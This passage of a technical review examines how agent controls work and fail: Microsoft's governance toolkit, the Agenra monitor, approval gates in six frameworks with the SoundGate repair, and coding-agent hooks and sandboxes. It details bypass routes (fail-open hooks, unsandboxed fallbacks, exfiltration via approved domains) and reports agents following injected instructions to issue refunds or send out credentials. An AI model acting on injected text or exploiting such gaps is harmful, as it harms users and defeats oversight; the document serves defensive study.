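The result is good evidence that instructions in a prompt are not a dependable control. It is weaker evidence of how well the toolkit would do against new attacks, because Microsoft wrote both the test and the toolkit. Even if the 45 adversarial prompts were a random sample of attacks, no successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

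The test also doesn't show how well the policy checks hold up when the process is compromised. The adversarial prompts try to make the model request a forbidden call, and the policy engine is intact when the request arrives. The test doesn't include attacks by a malicious package in the harness's process, which could call the mail library directly, remove the adapter or falsify the snapshot. The results also don't show whether the checks work better inside the process or outside it, because an external gateway that received the same calls and applied the same rules should have blocked them too.

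### Documented limits and later releases

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware that doesn't provide operating system or hardware isolation. For production, it recommends adding containers, which restrict a program's access to the rest of the machine, and network policies and access controls to catch attempts to escape.

The same document, as it stood in spring 2026, lists several ways in which an operator could believe that a rule is in force when it isn't:

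- If no policy is loaded, the toolkit allows every action. A developer could import it and forget the policy files, and the dashboard would still show the agent as "governed". A strict mode denies anything without an explicit rule.
- The toolkit checks each call separately. If the rules allow both reading a database and posting to Slack, an agent can read the customer list and post it to a public channel.
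- The audit log records what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it. It does not establish whether the action succeeded.
- An agent may keep an email token after finishing the task that needed it, and the toolkit neither tracks the token nor revokes it.

Microsoft's early descriptions overstated another feature, the toolkit's trust levels, which are called execution rings. In April, mosiddi compared them with a processor's privilege levels and wrote that an agent attempting an operation above its level would be blocked "just like a userspace process trying to access kernel memory". But a processor enforces that rule in hardware, while the toolkit relies on ordinary code. According to Microsoft's *Releases*, the rings were also "stubs" before version 3.6.0, which came out in May. Version 4.0.0, released in June, fixed ways to bypass authorization in the policy engine and made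 an in-process sandbox harder to escape through the standard library.

The latest version in the release notes is 4.1.0, dated 9 June 2026. By then, operators could set rate limits across all the agents in a workflow and write rules that depend on time or cost. Version 4.1.0 also lists the *agt-policies* package, which connects the toolkit to ACS. ACS lets a policy take earlier calls into account, so the spring limit on sequences no longer applies in every case. This works only if the host records those calls accurately and someone writes a rule that uses them.

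Microsoft also offers ways to move part of the check out of the process, including a sidecar, a second container that runs beside the agent's. In mosiddi's example, the agent OpenClaw runs in one container and the toolkit in the other, and they communicate over the machine's local network address. Microsoft added a ready-made container image for this in version 3.6.0. The separation makes it harder for a compromised agent to alter the policy engine. But if the agent's container holds its own credentials and has open network access, the agent can call its tools without going through the sidecar. The engine also keeps no state, so it relies on the context that the agent's side sends with each request.

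Microsoft describes the toolkit's MCP gateway as a layer between the MCP client and the tool servers that scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions, checks each call and inspects the results. In .NET, according to daily.dev's *Governing MCP tool calls in .NET with the Agent Governance Toolkit*, the gateway is part of the library and needs no external service. It can therefore run inside the agent's process, unlike a separate gateway such as Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. An operator has to find out where it runs before counting it as an external check.

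Aviatrix's *Containment Plugin for Microsoft Agent Control Specification* describes software that turns an ACS policy file into firewall rules outside the agent, so an agent that ignores its policy still cannot reach an unauthorized tool. This works for rules about destinations, but it would not separate messages to colleagues from messages to outsiders in the email example, because both go through the same mail server and differ in the recipient's address.

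### Agenra: a verified core in a separate process

ACS leaves the history with the host. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) moves it into a separate, long-running process. That process runs an authorization core written in Lean, a programming language that also lets developers write computer-checked proofs about their code. Python code translates the policy, forwards each call to the Lean process, runs the tool if that process allows it and reports the result back.

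Their main example is an agent that must take the public fields from a private report, look up Alice's address and email her the result once. The policy labels the report Confidential. A tool called Sanitize selects the public fields, and its output gets the label Public. Each tool result also has a handle, a reference that the agent uses in later calls. When the agent asks to send a message, four things happen:

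1. Python passes the handles for the message and the recipient to Lean.
2. Lean retrieves the values it stored for them, so the agent cannot submit the private report and describe it as the summary.
3. Lean checks that the message is Public and came from Sanitize, that the recipient matches the address from the approved lookup, and that neither the user's permissions nor the application's limit has run out.
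4. If every check passes, Lean uses up the permission before Python calls the mail tool. A failed send still counts, which prevents a second attempt.

The computer-checked proofs establish, for example, that an allowed message came from the required tool and that no permission exceeds its quota. They assume that Python forwards every relevant call and then runs exactly the operation that Lean checked, and that the tools do only what their declarations state.

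The separate process therefore makes tampering harder, but it does not guarantee that every tool call is checked. Python code cannot reset a spent permission by changing a variable in its own memory, as it could if the host kept the count. However, a hostile package in the Python process could call the mail tool directly, and Lean would never receive the request. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their boundary does not isolate arbitrary Python code. They also require the framework to pass on refusals, because a framework that logs the error and runs the tool anyway defeats the check.

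The extra process adds little delay. Workflows of three to five calls took a median of 1.27 to 3.04 milliseconds with the Lean core, compared with 0.76 to 1.52 milliseconds with a Python version. Registering a task took about 22 milliseconds but happens only once per task.

Keeping count of permissions makes policies harder to edit. Suppose a task may delete A once and B once, and Agenra searches the permissions in order, starting with the one for B. If an administrator widens that permission to cover either object, deleting A uses it up, and the agent can no longer delete B afterwards. It can, however, delete A twice. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues built checks for such changes and tested them on 51 revisions they had written themselves. The checks approved all 21 revisions that kept the required workflows possible and none of the 30 that broke one.

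The researchers also tested the monitor with live agents. Attacks made an unguarded agent based on the model Qwen send the private report in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra and a simpler handwritten guard each reduced this to zero. The agent completed its task in only 5 of 20 runs, with or without a guard. These trials used an early policy that did not require the message to come from Sanitize. When the researchers later replayed the agents' recorded calls, Agenra allowed five messages with unauthorized content that the simpler guard blocked. The proofs could not reveal the missing requirement because the core was enforcing the policy as written. Adding the requirement blocked all five messages, but an attacker's text can still pass if the agent runs it through Sanitize first, unless another rule restricts Sanitize's inputs.

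## Approval gates in six agent frameworks, and SoundGate, an external repair

Microsoft's toolkit can require a person's approval for a tool call, but the framework underneath has to make the call wait. Frameworks also offer functions for cancelling a run or ending it at a deadline. Khan's *Stop Means Stop* (July 2026) tests whether these functions hold back actions in six open-source frameworks, and none passed every test. The failures occurred without an attacker, when the frameworks lost control of actions they were running in parallel, repeating after a pause or trying to cancel.

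### What stopping should mean

The tests concern side effects, which are changes outside the program, such as a sent email or a card payment. Khan argues that an operator who installs these controls reasonably expects four things:

- While a request for approval is pending, the side effect does not happen.
- After a rejection, it never happens.
- When the run resumes, it does not repeat a side effect that it has already completed.
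- After a cancellation, no further side effect of that run happens. Khan applies the same rule to timeouts.

Some of the frameworks' documentation encourages this reading. OpenAI tells developers that when a tool needs approval, "the run pauses until you approve or reject it". LangChain, which develops LangGraph, describes its interrupt function as a way to pause the whole graph of steps. Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* makes a narrower promise. A developer marks individual functions as needing approval, and the tutorial does not address other calls the agent makes at the same time.

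The six frameworks are LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. They schedule work differently. LangGraph runs a graph of steps in rounds, LlamaIndex reacts to events, Microsoft's framework passes messages between components, and the OpenAI SDK runs several tool calls from one model reply at once. A fault that appears in all six is therefore unlikely to be one developer's mistake.

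Khan's basic tests give each framework a fixed plan, with no language model, and record which side effects happen and when. A model might request two tools together in one run and one after the other in the next, which would make it hard to separate the model's choices from the framework's behaviour. Where the framework expects a model's reply, as OpenAI's does, a script supplies it. Khan got the same results in at least three separate environments.

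### An approval that comes too late

Suppose a LangGraph workflow handles a customer complaint in two parallel branches. One branch asks a manager to approve the case, and the other issues a refund. The run then goes as follows:

1. LangGraph starts both branches in the same round.
2. The first branch calls the interrupt function, which suspends that branch.
3. The second branch sends the refund to the payment service.
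4. LangGraph ends the round, saves its state and reports to the calling program that the run is waiting for approval.
5. The manager rejects the case, but the customer already has the money.

Khan confirmed this with a real web request, which reached a local server 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection. A quicker manager would not have helped, because nobody can answer the approval request until step 4.

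All five frameworks in which Khan tested an approval gate let the parallel side effect through. Khan did not test a gate in the sixth framework, CrewAI, because Khan classed its human-input feature as a review that happens after a tool has run. However, CrewAI's *Tool Call Hooks* gives code for a hook that asks a person before the tool runs and blocks the call unless the person types "yes". Developers can therefore build an approval gate in CrewAI, but Khan's results do not show whether a parallel call would get past it.

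The position of the approval step affects which side effects happen while a workflow is paused for approval. Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval step and up to three side effects. All 577 side effects that shared a round with the approval step happened during the pause. None of the 363 that came after the approval step on the same path did, nor did any of the 331 on other branches that LangGraph had scheduled for later rounds.

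An approval step in LangGraph therefore protects whatever comes after it, but an operator may wrongly believe it protects the whole run. In the refund example, a developer could avoid the problem by putting the approval step before the refund instead of beside it. This order is harder to guarantee when a model chooses which tools to call together and some of the risky tools have no approval step of their own.

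### Resumption, cancellation and timeouts

LangGraph also repeated side effects after a pause. When a person answers an approval request, LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from its beginning, so if the step charged a card before it asked for approval, it charges the card again. LangChain documents this and tells developers to put side effects after the interrupt or make them safe to repeat. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's did not have this fault because they save completed work and reuse it when they resume.

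Whether cancellation worked depended on how the tool ran. A framework can cancel Python's asynchronous code at the points where it gives up control. But many tools run in a separate worker thread, which Python can't cancel this way, so an email can still go out after the framework reports that it has cancelled the run. All five Python frameworks had this fault. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous code carried on, because JavaScript can't interrupt a pending operation of this kind.

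Timeouts gave the most varied results. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no timeout for a whole run in the versions Khan tested, so the tests set a deadline in the surrounding program. In both, the side effect happened after the program had reported the timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the tool had finished and its side effect had happened, so the caller waited past the deadline without preventing the side effect. OpenAI's SDK cancelled asynchronous tools correctly and rejected timeouts for tools it could not interrupt, so developers learn about the limitation while setting up the agent instead of during an incident.

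| Framework | Parallel effect during approval | Repeated effect on resumption | Effect after cancellation | Effect after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes from a worker thread, no from async code | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes from a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes from a worker thread, no from async code | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes from a worker thread, no from async code | No |
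| CrewAI | Not tested | Not tested | Yes from a worker thread | Effect comes first, then a late timeout report |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 reports from other people that fit these categories. Six concern repeated work on resumption and two concern cancellation. The other five describe trouble with several simultaneous approval requests, but none describes a side effect that happened while a person was deciding. User reports therefore independently support the resumption and cancellation faults, while the evidence for the approval fault comes from Khan's own tests. Khan suggests that operators may not notice the approval fault, or may blame the tool.

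### How often models trigger the fault

A model can set off the approval fault only if it requests a risky tool and at least one other tool in the same reply. Khan wrote ten tasks that might lead to this, such as looking something up and then making a transfer, and ran each 100 times per model. GPT-4o combined the calls in 14% of the runs in which it used the risky tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. On one clean-up task, GPT-4o's rate was 75%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates may not carry over to newer models.

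The rate also depended on the service that supplied the model. Through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, Llama 3.3 almost never combined calls. Khan suspected that caution was not the reason and tested this by removing the risky tool from one task, leaving two harmless lookups. GPT-4o still requested both lookups together in 12 of 15 trials, while Llama and two other models never did in 90 trials. Llama combined the risky call with another in 8% of usable runs when Khan reached it through a different provider. Testing a model through only one service can therefore make it look safer than it is.

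Khan then connected live models to LangGraph, using the three tasks most likely to cause trouble. A side effect happened during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs.

| Model | Runs with an effect during the pause, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

In every run where the model combined the calls, the side effect got through. Khan does not present this as a surprise, because every run used the same workflow, with the approval request on one branch and the risky action on the other. The random workflows had already shown that LangGraph lets the side effect through in that layout. The 215 leaks therefore measure how often these models combine calls on tasks chosen to encourage it, not how often an approval step placed directly in front of a risky tool would fail.

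The models were more orderly on tasks that Khan had not written. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o and Claude called tools on τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service. The models often looked up several things at once but usually made changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns that included a change also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 turns with changes, and Claude never did.

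This habit offers little protection when a task calls for two separate actions. Khan gave GPT-4o five such tasks, such as deploying software and notifying the team, and it requested both actions together in all 500 runs. About 39% of τ-bench's retail tasks and 30% of its airline tasks need at least two changes, so tasks of this general kind are not rare, although τ-bench's tasks are invented too.

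An attacker can also encourage this pattern. Khan hid a refund instruction in a support ticket. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside ordinary lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. The refund went through during the pause in all 121 of those runs.

### How SoundGate works

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a small Rust program that runs as its own process. A developer wraps each tool that has side effects so that it runs only if SoundGate returns "release". The wrapper takes 22 lines of Python, and the framework's code doesn't change.

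Each request contains an identifier for the run, a key that names the action, such as a refund for a particular order, and a flag that indicates whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If SoundGate has already released this action in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
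4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it and record the release.

In the refund example, LangGraph still starts both branches together, but the second branch now has to submit the refund to SoundGate, which holds it. If the manager rejects the refund, SoundGate also refuses every later attempt with the same key. If LangGraph restarts a step that has already charged a card, SoundGate reports the second charge as a duplicate. If a worker thread survives a cancellation, the first rule stops its email. Khan calls this last protection a fence. Other branches can keep reading data and computing during a hold, because the hold applies only to the submitted action.

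SoundGate depends on well-chosen keys. If the wrapper generates a new key whenever a step restarts, SoundGate can't detect the repeat, and if two different refunds share a key, it blocks the second one. Khan's integrations used the developer's name for each action as the key, which stays the same when a step runs again.

SoundGate also records the release before the tool acts. If the tool's process crashes after the release is recorded but before it sends a payment, for example, the payment never goes out, and a retry under the same key fails as a duplicate. Missing a payment is usually better than paying twice, but someone has to notice that it is missing.

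SoundGate accepts all three items in the wrapper's request without checking them, and it does not receive the refund's amount or payee. A hostile package in the harness's process could set the flag to "no approval needed", or ask permission for one action and carry out another. Khan leaves such attacks out of scope. SoundGate does require a cryptographic code on each human decision, so an attacker who can reach it over the network can't forge an approval without the secret key. But it mainly defends against a framework that schedules actions badly, and offers much less protection against one that an attacker controls. It also doesn't assess whether a refund is justified, which is left to the approver or to policy middleware such as Microsoft's toolkit.

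With wrappers in place, SoundGate stopped every fault Khan had found in the six frameworks. It also reduced the 215 leaks to zero in the same 1,200 runs and released none of the refunds from the malicious support ticket.

### The proofs and the cost

To check the rules above, Khan used Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust code, to prove that a model of SoundGate never releases a rejected action, the same action twice, or anything from a cancelled run, and that it holds each action that needs approval until someone approves it. A second model, written in the specification language TLA+, covers requests that arrive at the same time. A program searched all of this model's roughly 75 million states for up to four runs and three keys and found no violation. A computer-checked proof then extended the result to any number of runs and keys.

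These proofs concern models of SoundGate, so Khan needed separate evidence that the actual program behaves the same way. A test applied 12 million random operations to the program and the model, and their results never differed. A tool called Loom tried the possible orderings of two threads on the real code in three small scenarios. These tests are strong evidence that the program matches the model, but they do not prove it. The network code, Rust's standard library and the operating system also remain in the trusted computing base.

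The work exposed two bugs in SoundGate. In the first, a wrapper could resubmit a held action with the approval flag off, and SoundGate would release it. A later approval would then release it a second time. In the second, rejecting an action that had already gone ahead left SoundGate with contradictory records. Khan fixed both. Ordinary tests had missed them even though the program is small, which supports Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to analyse completely.

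The delay is minor for most agents. Khan ran 20 retail tasks from τ-bench with SoundGate approving every change automatically. SoundGate released all 20 changes that the agent submitted, adding a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, in episodes that lasted more than half a minute. Compared with runs without SoundGate, the agent did better on three tasks and worse on five. Khan attributes these differences to chance, which is plausible because SoundGate refused nothing, but 20 tasks are too few to rule out a small effect.

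SoundGate can wait for the disk to save its records so that they survive a crash. In that mode, it admitted about 12,000 actions a second when 128 clients sent requests at once, because it could save many records together. With a single client, it admitted 124 a second, and the client waited about 10 milliseconds for each. That is still short compared with the time a model takes to reply or a person takes to decide.

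SoundGate also reduces availability, because the wrappers block every action with side effects while it is down. Khan built a version that keeps copies on three servers. In a test that killed the leading server, another took over within 1.9 seconds without losing the record of earlier releases. The proofs do not cover the software that coordinates the copies.

### Making every action reach the gate

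SoundGate can only stop actions that someone submits to it. If a developer forgets to wrap one tool, that tool works as before and nobody gets a warning. Khan built two mechanisms that let the Linux kernel catch such omissions.

The first puts the tool's process in a network namespace, a private network environment the kernel maintains for a group of processes. Khan's namespace contains SoundGate and has no outside connection. The five Python frameworks passed their SoundGate tests in this environment, and when an unwrapped tool tried to reach an external address, the kernel returned a "network unreachable" error.

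The second uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small verified programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. Khan's programs run whenever a process in the restricted group tries to open a connection or send a message to a network address, and they block every address except SoundGate's. This method needs no separate network environment.

With either method, if a developer forgets the wrapper, the tool produces an error the first time it runs. The developer then has a broken tool to fix, which is much better than a control that silently does nothing.

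However, SoundGate only gives permission, and the wrapper then carries out the action from the tool's own process. If that process can reach nothing except SoundGate, it can't send an approved email. Khan's confined tests avoided this problem because they needed no outside service and used scripts in place of the model. In a real deployment, a component outside the confined area would have to send the email, much as Ostia's trusted process opened files for the program it restrained. If the operator instead opens a route from the tool's process to the mail server, other code in that process can use the route without SoundGate's approval.

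Neither method covers actions that don't use the network. A tool might write to a shared folder that a deployment service watches, or pass a message to another local program through a socket or shared memory. Khan tested an unwrapped tool on all three channels and found that it could use all of them without restrictions, but none under a seccomp profile. Seccomp is a Linux feature that limits which system calls a process may make. Since many tools need to write files, Khan also used Landlock, another Linux feature, to allow writes in only one folder. An operator has to apply these restrictions to each tool, and any channel left out stays open. All of the methods are specific to Linux.

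### Could the frameworks fix this themselves?

Khan accepts that the frameworks' developers could correct these scheduling faults, and describes three options for a framework that runs branches in parallel and pauses only the branch that requests approval. The framework can make every side effect in that round wait for the decision, which gives up some parallelism. It can let side effects happen during the pause. Or it can send each side effect through a component that tracks decisions and that the scheduler can't bypass. That component could be part of the framework.

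LangChain already offers the first option in its ready-made approval middleware. According to LangChain, the default mode examines the model's reply before any requested tools run and asks for all the approvals it needs together, so harmless calls in the same reply wait too. LangChain now recommends a newer mode for new agents and plans to make it the default. In this mode, each call that needs approval pauses separately, and calls that need none run immediately. This is sensible if the developer has marked every risky tool, but a risky tool the developer missed can run while a person is considering another call in the same reply.

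Such fixes can introduce new faults. LangChain lets a developer supply a function that decides whether a call needs approval, and it runs that function again when the agent resumes. If the function returns a different result the second time, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. The result could change if the function checks the time of day or an account balance, for example. In the newer mode, if a program sends several answers together and one is invalid, some tools may run while their requests still appear pending. Answering those requests again runs the tools a second time.

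Another suggestion is to move the agent to a durable-execution engine, which records each completed step so that a program can continue after a crash. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a widely used engine of this kind:

- Temporal did not repeat a completed side effect, even when Khan forced it to replay the whole history.
- A parallel side effect still happened while the workflow was waiting for approval. Temporal's documentation does not promise otherwise.
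- A cancelled tool stopped only if it sent regular heartbeat signals, which are how Temporal delivers a cancellation. Without them, the side effect happened anyway.
- A tool that ran past its deadline could still complete its side effect.

Rewriting an agent for Temporal would fix repeated effects and, with some care, cancellation, but the team would still need something to hold back parallel actions while an approval is pending. Khan added the SoundGate wrapper to Temporal, and the wrapper held the parallel action and enforced the rejection there too.

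The check may not need to run in a separate process. LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI all prevented repeated effects from inside their frameworks, and Khan also distributes an in-process version of SoundGate for lower latency. All the successful repairs keep a reliable record of what has already happened and check it immediately before each side effect. The reasons for running SoundGate separately are mostly practical. A company with several frameworks can install the same gate for all of them and keep it through upgrades, the gate's records can survive a crash of the harness, and the kernel can block network routes that bypass the gate.

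LangChain gives similar advice to developers who handle approvals in an external system. When the agent resumes, it should take this only as a sign that the person has returned, and check in the external system whether the job is approved.

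## Coding agents: hooks, command rules and sandboxes compared by experiment

SoundGate can hold a refund because the refund has its own tool. A coding agent, however, does much of its work through a shell, a single tool that can delete files, install packages or send data over the network. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI therefore combine checks in the harness with limits that the operating system enforces. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) switched such protections on and off in six coding agents and measured how often planted attacks took effect.

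### Three layers around a shell command

Claude Code has permission rules, hooks and a sandbox. A permission rule names a tool and, if needed, a pattern for its arguments. For example, `Bash(git push *)` covers shell commands that begin with "git push". The sandbox limits the files and network addresses that a shell command can reach. When the agent asks to run a project's tests, the layers act in this order:

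1. Claude Code runs any hooks registered for shell commands and gives each one the text of the command. Any of them can block the call.
2. Claude Code compares the command with its deny rules, then its ask rules, then its allow rules. The first match decides.
3. If no rule matches, Claude Code usually asks the user, but not for commands on its built-in list of read-only ones.
4. If the sandbox is on, the operating system restricts the command while it runs.

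According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a hook can block a call that an allow rule would permit, but a hook's approval can't override a deny or ask rule.

Codex CLI has similar controls. Zhu and colleagues list the `approval_policy` setting, which determines whether Codex asks the user for approval, and the `sandbox_mode` setting, which determines whether commands can only read, can also write within the project folder, or can do anything.

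| Layer in Claude Code | What enforces it | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | The harness | All tools, before they run | What a program does once it has started |
| Hooks before tool calls | The harness, following the hook's answer | Tool calls that match the hook's filter | Actions that involve no tool call |
| Sandbox | The operating system, with a proxy for network traffic | Shell commands and every program they start | Built-in file and web tools, hooks, local MCP servers |

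### Rules that depend on the command's text

Claude Code splits a compound command into its parts and requires a rule to match each one, so permission to run one command doesn't extend to another joined to it. For symbolic links, a deny rule applies if either the link or the file it leads to matches, while an allow rule applies only if both do.

Even so, Anthropic calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile". If a rule names a download program and one website, an extra space in the command can stop the rule from matching. This usually just causes an unnecessary prompt if the rule is an allow rule, but a deny rule that fails to match can let through the command it was meant to block. Some programs exist to start other programs, and a broad rule that allows one of these also allows whatever it starts.

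File rules have a related limit. A rule against reading a secret file covers Claude Code's own file tools and a few shell commands that Claude Code recognises, such as `cat`, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe deny patterns on commands as "guardrails against accidents, not security against a determined subprocess". That is fair, but accidents are common enough to make guardrails useful.

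### Hooks that fail, and calls that never reach them

A hook in Claude Code can be an external program like YUL's, a web service, a tool on an MCP server or a prompt to a language model. Even a hook that runs in a separate process depends on the harness to start it, pass it the right data and enforce its decision.

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists several actions that a hook on tool calls can miss:

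- If the user mentions a file with the `@` sign, Claude Code normally inserts its contents into the prompt without a tool call, so a hook on the file-reading tool doesn't run.
- If the user types the name of a skill, which is a reusable set of instructions, a hook on the tool that loads skills doesn't run.
- On Windows, commands may go through a separate PowerShell tool, and a hook registered only for the Bash tool doesn't run for them.
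- A tool called Monitor can also start shell commands. Hooks registered for Bash have covered these only since version 2.1.314.

The first two require the user to act, so they matter mostly for rules about which data may enter the conversation. The PowerShell and Monitor cases affect what the agent can do by itself. They resemble the gap in the SASI example that listed only one method for reading a file.

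A hook can also fail when the harness does call it. If a hook program crashes with status 1, the usual Unix code for failure, Claude Code reports an error and normally carries on with the call. The same happens if someone mistypes the path to the program, so a policy hook may never run. If a hook hangs, Claude Code cancels it after ten minutes by default and continues with the call. Permission rules and prompts still apply in all these cases, but calls that only the hook would have blocked can go through.

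Since Claude Code version 2.1.295, an operator can set `onFailure` to "block" for hooks that are programs or web services. Claude Code then refuses the call if the hook crashes, times out or returns invalid output. Anthropic suggests testing this by asking the agent to run a harmless command while the hook's script is missing. Callback functions that developers register through Anthropic's library for building agents, the Agent SDK, already block a tool call when they time out. Where a check runs therefore does not determine whether its failure lets an action through.

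Anthropic also recommends permission rules over hooks for a firm allow or deny, because the filter that decides when to start a hook is "best-effort". A hook is more useful for logic that a pattern can't express, such as checking a command against a company's list of approved packages.

Some plugins run in the harness's own process instead. In Claude Code, such a plugin is called a mod and registers JavaScript functions that the harness calls directly. Nous Research's *Event Hooks* describes a similar arrangement for the Hermes agent, which imports a Python file into its gateway process. The imported code runs without a sandbox and has the same access as the gateway, including any credentials the gateway has loaded. A faulty or malicious plugin could therefore alter the harness.

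External hook programs can also do damage, because Claude Code runs them with the user's full permissions. A malicious one can read, change or delete any file that the user can.

### The sandbox and approval fatigue

According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, Claude Code sandboxes commands with Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, and with a tool called bubblewrap on Linux. By default, a sandboxed command can write only inside the folder where the agent is working, can read most files on the computer, and can reach only approved internet domains. These limits also apply to every program the command starts, so a Python script that tries to open a forbidden file is blocked just as `cat` would be.

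Network traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the name of the requested site but doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't tell a download from an upload to the same site. Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com can let an attacker send data out, and that code may be able to hide its real destination from the proxy.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Anthropic explains that the built-in file and web tools follow permission rules instead, while hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. If a permission rule forbids reading a file, Claude Code copies that rule into the sandbox, so it applies to both the file tool and shell commands. A sandbox setting that forbids reading the same file does not stop the file tool. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic advises running the whole Claude Code process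 in a container or in the company's separate sandbox program.

An operator also must check that the sandbox is on. If it can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and by default runs commands without it. When a sandbox restriction makes a command fail, the agent can also ask to run the command outside the sandbox. That request goes through the ordinary permission process, so a rule or a person may approve it. Administrators can turn off both behaviours. One setting makes a missing sandbox an error, and another ignores the agent's requests to run commands outside it.

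Anthropic built the sandbox partly because people tire of approving actions. The company's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the prompts accumulated. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of a coding agent's requests are probably harmless. But someone who approves almost every request can easily miss the rare one that should be refused.

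The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent could run many commands inside its limits without asking. This figure measures interruptions, not attacks prevented. Fewer prompts could still improve security if users look more carefully at those that remain, but Anthropic reports no measurement of this.

Claude Code's auto mode can also reduce permission prompts by having a classifier model review actions in place of the user. Anthropic reports that it stops about 83% of "overeager" actions before they happen. The roughly 17% that it misses are a reason to keep a limit that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

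In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. The prompt also told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, safeguards that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would stop such an attack. The default sandbox allows most reads, so the network limit would probably have to stop the leak unless the operator had also blocked access to the credentials folder.

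These limits apply only to commands that run inside the sandbox. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that injected text or a hasty approval could cause that process to let a command run outside it. The first version of Claude Cowork, which ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, had no such process.

### Which protections coding agents have

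Zhu and colleagues surveyed 40 coding agents, 27 open-source and 13 closed-source. They sorted the agents' security features into ten mechanisms and rated each agent on each mechanism, which gave 400 ratings. Three language models and two researchers made the ratings independently, using documentation and source code where it was available. At least three of the five agreed in 382 cases, and the researchers settled the other 18 with a colleague.

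The survey confirmed that a mechanism was present in 205 cases and absent in 83. It left the other 112 unresolved, including 69 of the 130 cases for closed-source agents. A buyer who relies on a vendor's public documents may therefore be unable to tell whether a protection exists.

Of the 205 confirmed mechanisms, 109 are opt-in, so the user must turn them on. This total includes auto-approve, which removes a protection by skipping some or all confirmations. Auto-approve is opt-in in 26 of the 30 agents that have it, which is the safer default. Excluding it, 83 of the remaining 175 mechanisms are opt-in, a little under half. Some of these are off by default for good reason. Read-only mode is opt-in in 30 of 31 cases, and a coding agent is of little use if it can't edit files.

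### The experiment

To test the mechanisms, Zhu and colleagues prepared 23 coding tasks and planted attacks in the files, tool descriptions and services the agent would encounter. In one task, the user asks the agent to repair a job scheduler, but the project's maintenance notes falsely claim that the agent must first empty the job queue. In every task, the user's request is legitimate and the agent can complete it without carrying out the attack.

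The six agents were Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot, all running the model GLM-5.2. Zhu and colleagues ran each task ten times with a mechanism on and ten times with it off, where the agent supported both, and kept the other security settings the same. Each of the 2,500 trials ran in a fresh container. Automatic checks of files, databases and server records then measured how much of the requested work the agent had done and which attacks had taken effect. The percentages below are shares of these checks, and one trial can include several.

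| Mechanism turned on | Usual kind of control | Agents compared | Attack effects, off to on | Task checks passed, off to on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve | Harness stops asking | 6 | 29.2% to 95.6% | 77.1% to 95.4% |
| Command allowlist | Check on command text | 6 | 98.1% to 50.0% | 99.2% to 97.7% |
| Command denylist | Check on command text | 4 | 41.7% to 1.3% | 94.6% to 99.8% |
| MCP permissions | Check on server and tool | 6 | 82.2% to 54.2% | 73.3% to 73.9% |
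| Network isolation | Operating-system sandbox in Codex CLI | 6 | 57.1% to 0.8% | 90.9% to 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | Operating-system sandbox in Codex CLI | 6 | 8.3% to 0.8% | 69.8% to 35.8% |
| Path restriction | Operating-system sandbox in Codex CLI | 4 | 95.0% to 46.9% | 81.6% to 81.9% |

The rows can't be used to rank the mechanisms, because each was tested on its own tasks and attacks. For example, the denylist result doesn't show that denylists are better than allowlists. A denylist works well when it covers the commands an attack uses, but a real attacker can look for commands it leaves out.

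*Auto-approve.* Turning auto-approve on raised attack effects in all six agents. In the trials with it off, another model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered the permission requests instead of a person, so the 29.2% describes that reviewer and not a developer who approves 93% of prompts. Results with this reviewer also varied widely between agents. 81.7% of the attack effects occurred in Codex CLI and none in Qwen Code, but Qwen Code also passed only half of its task checks. The agents probably differ in which actions they submit for approval.

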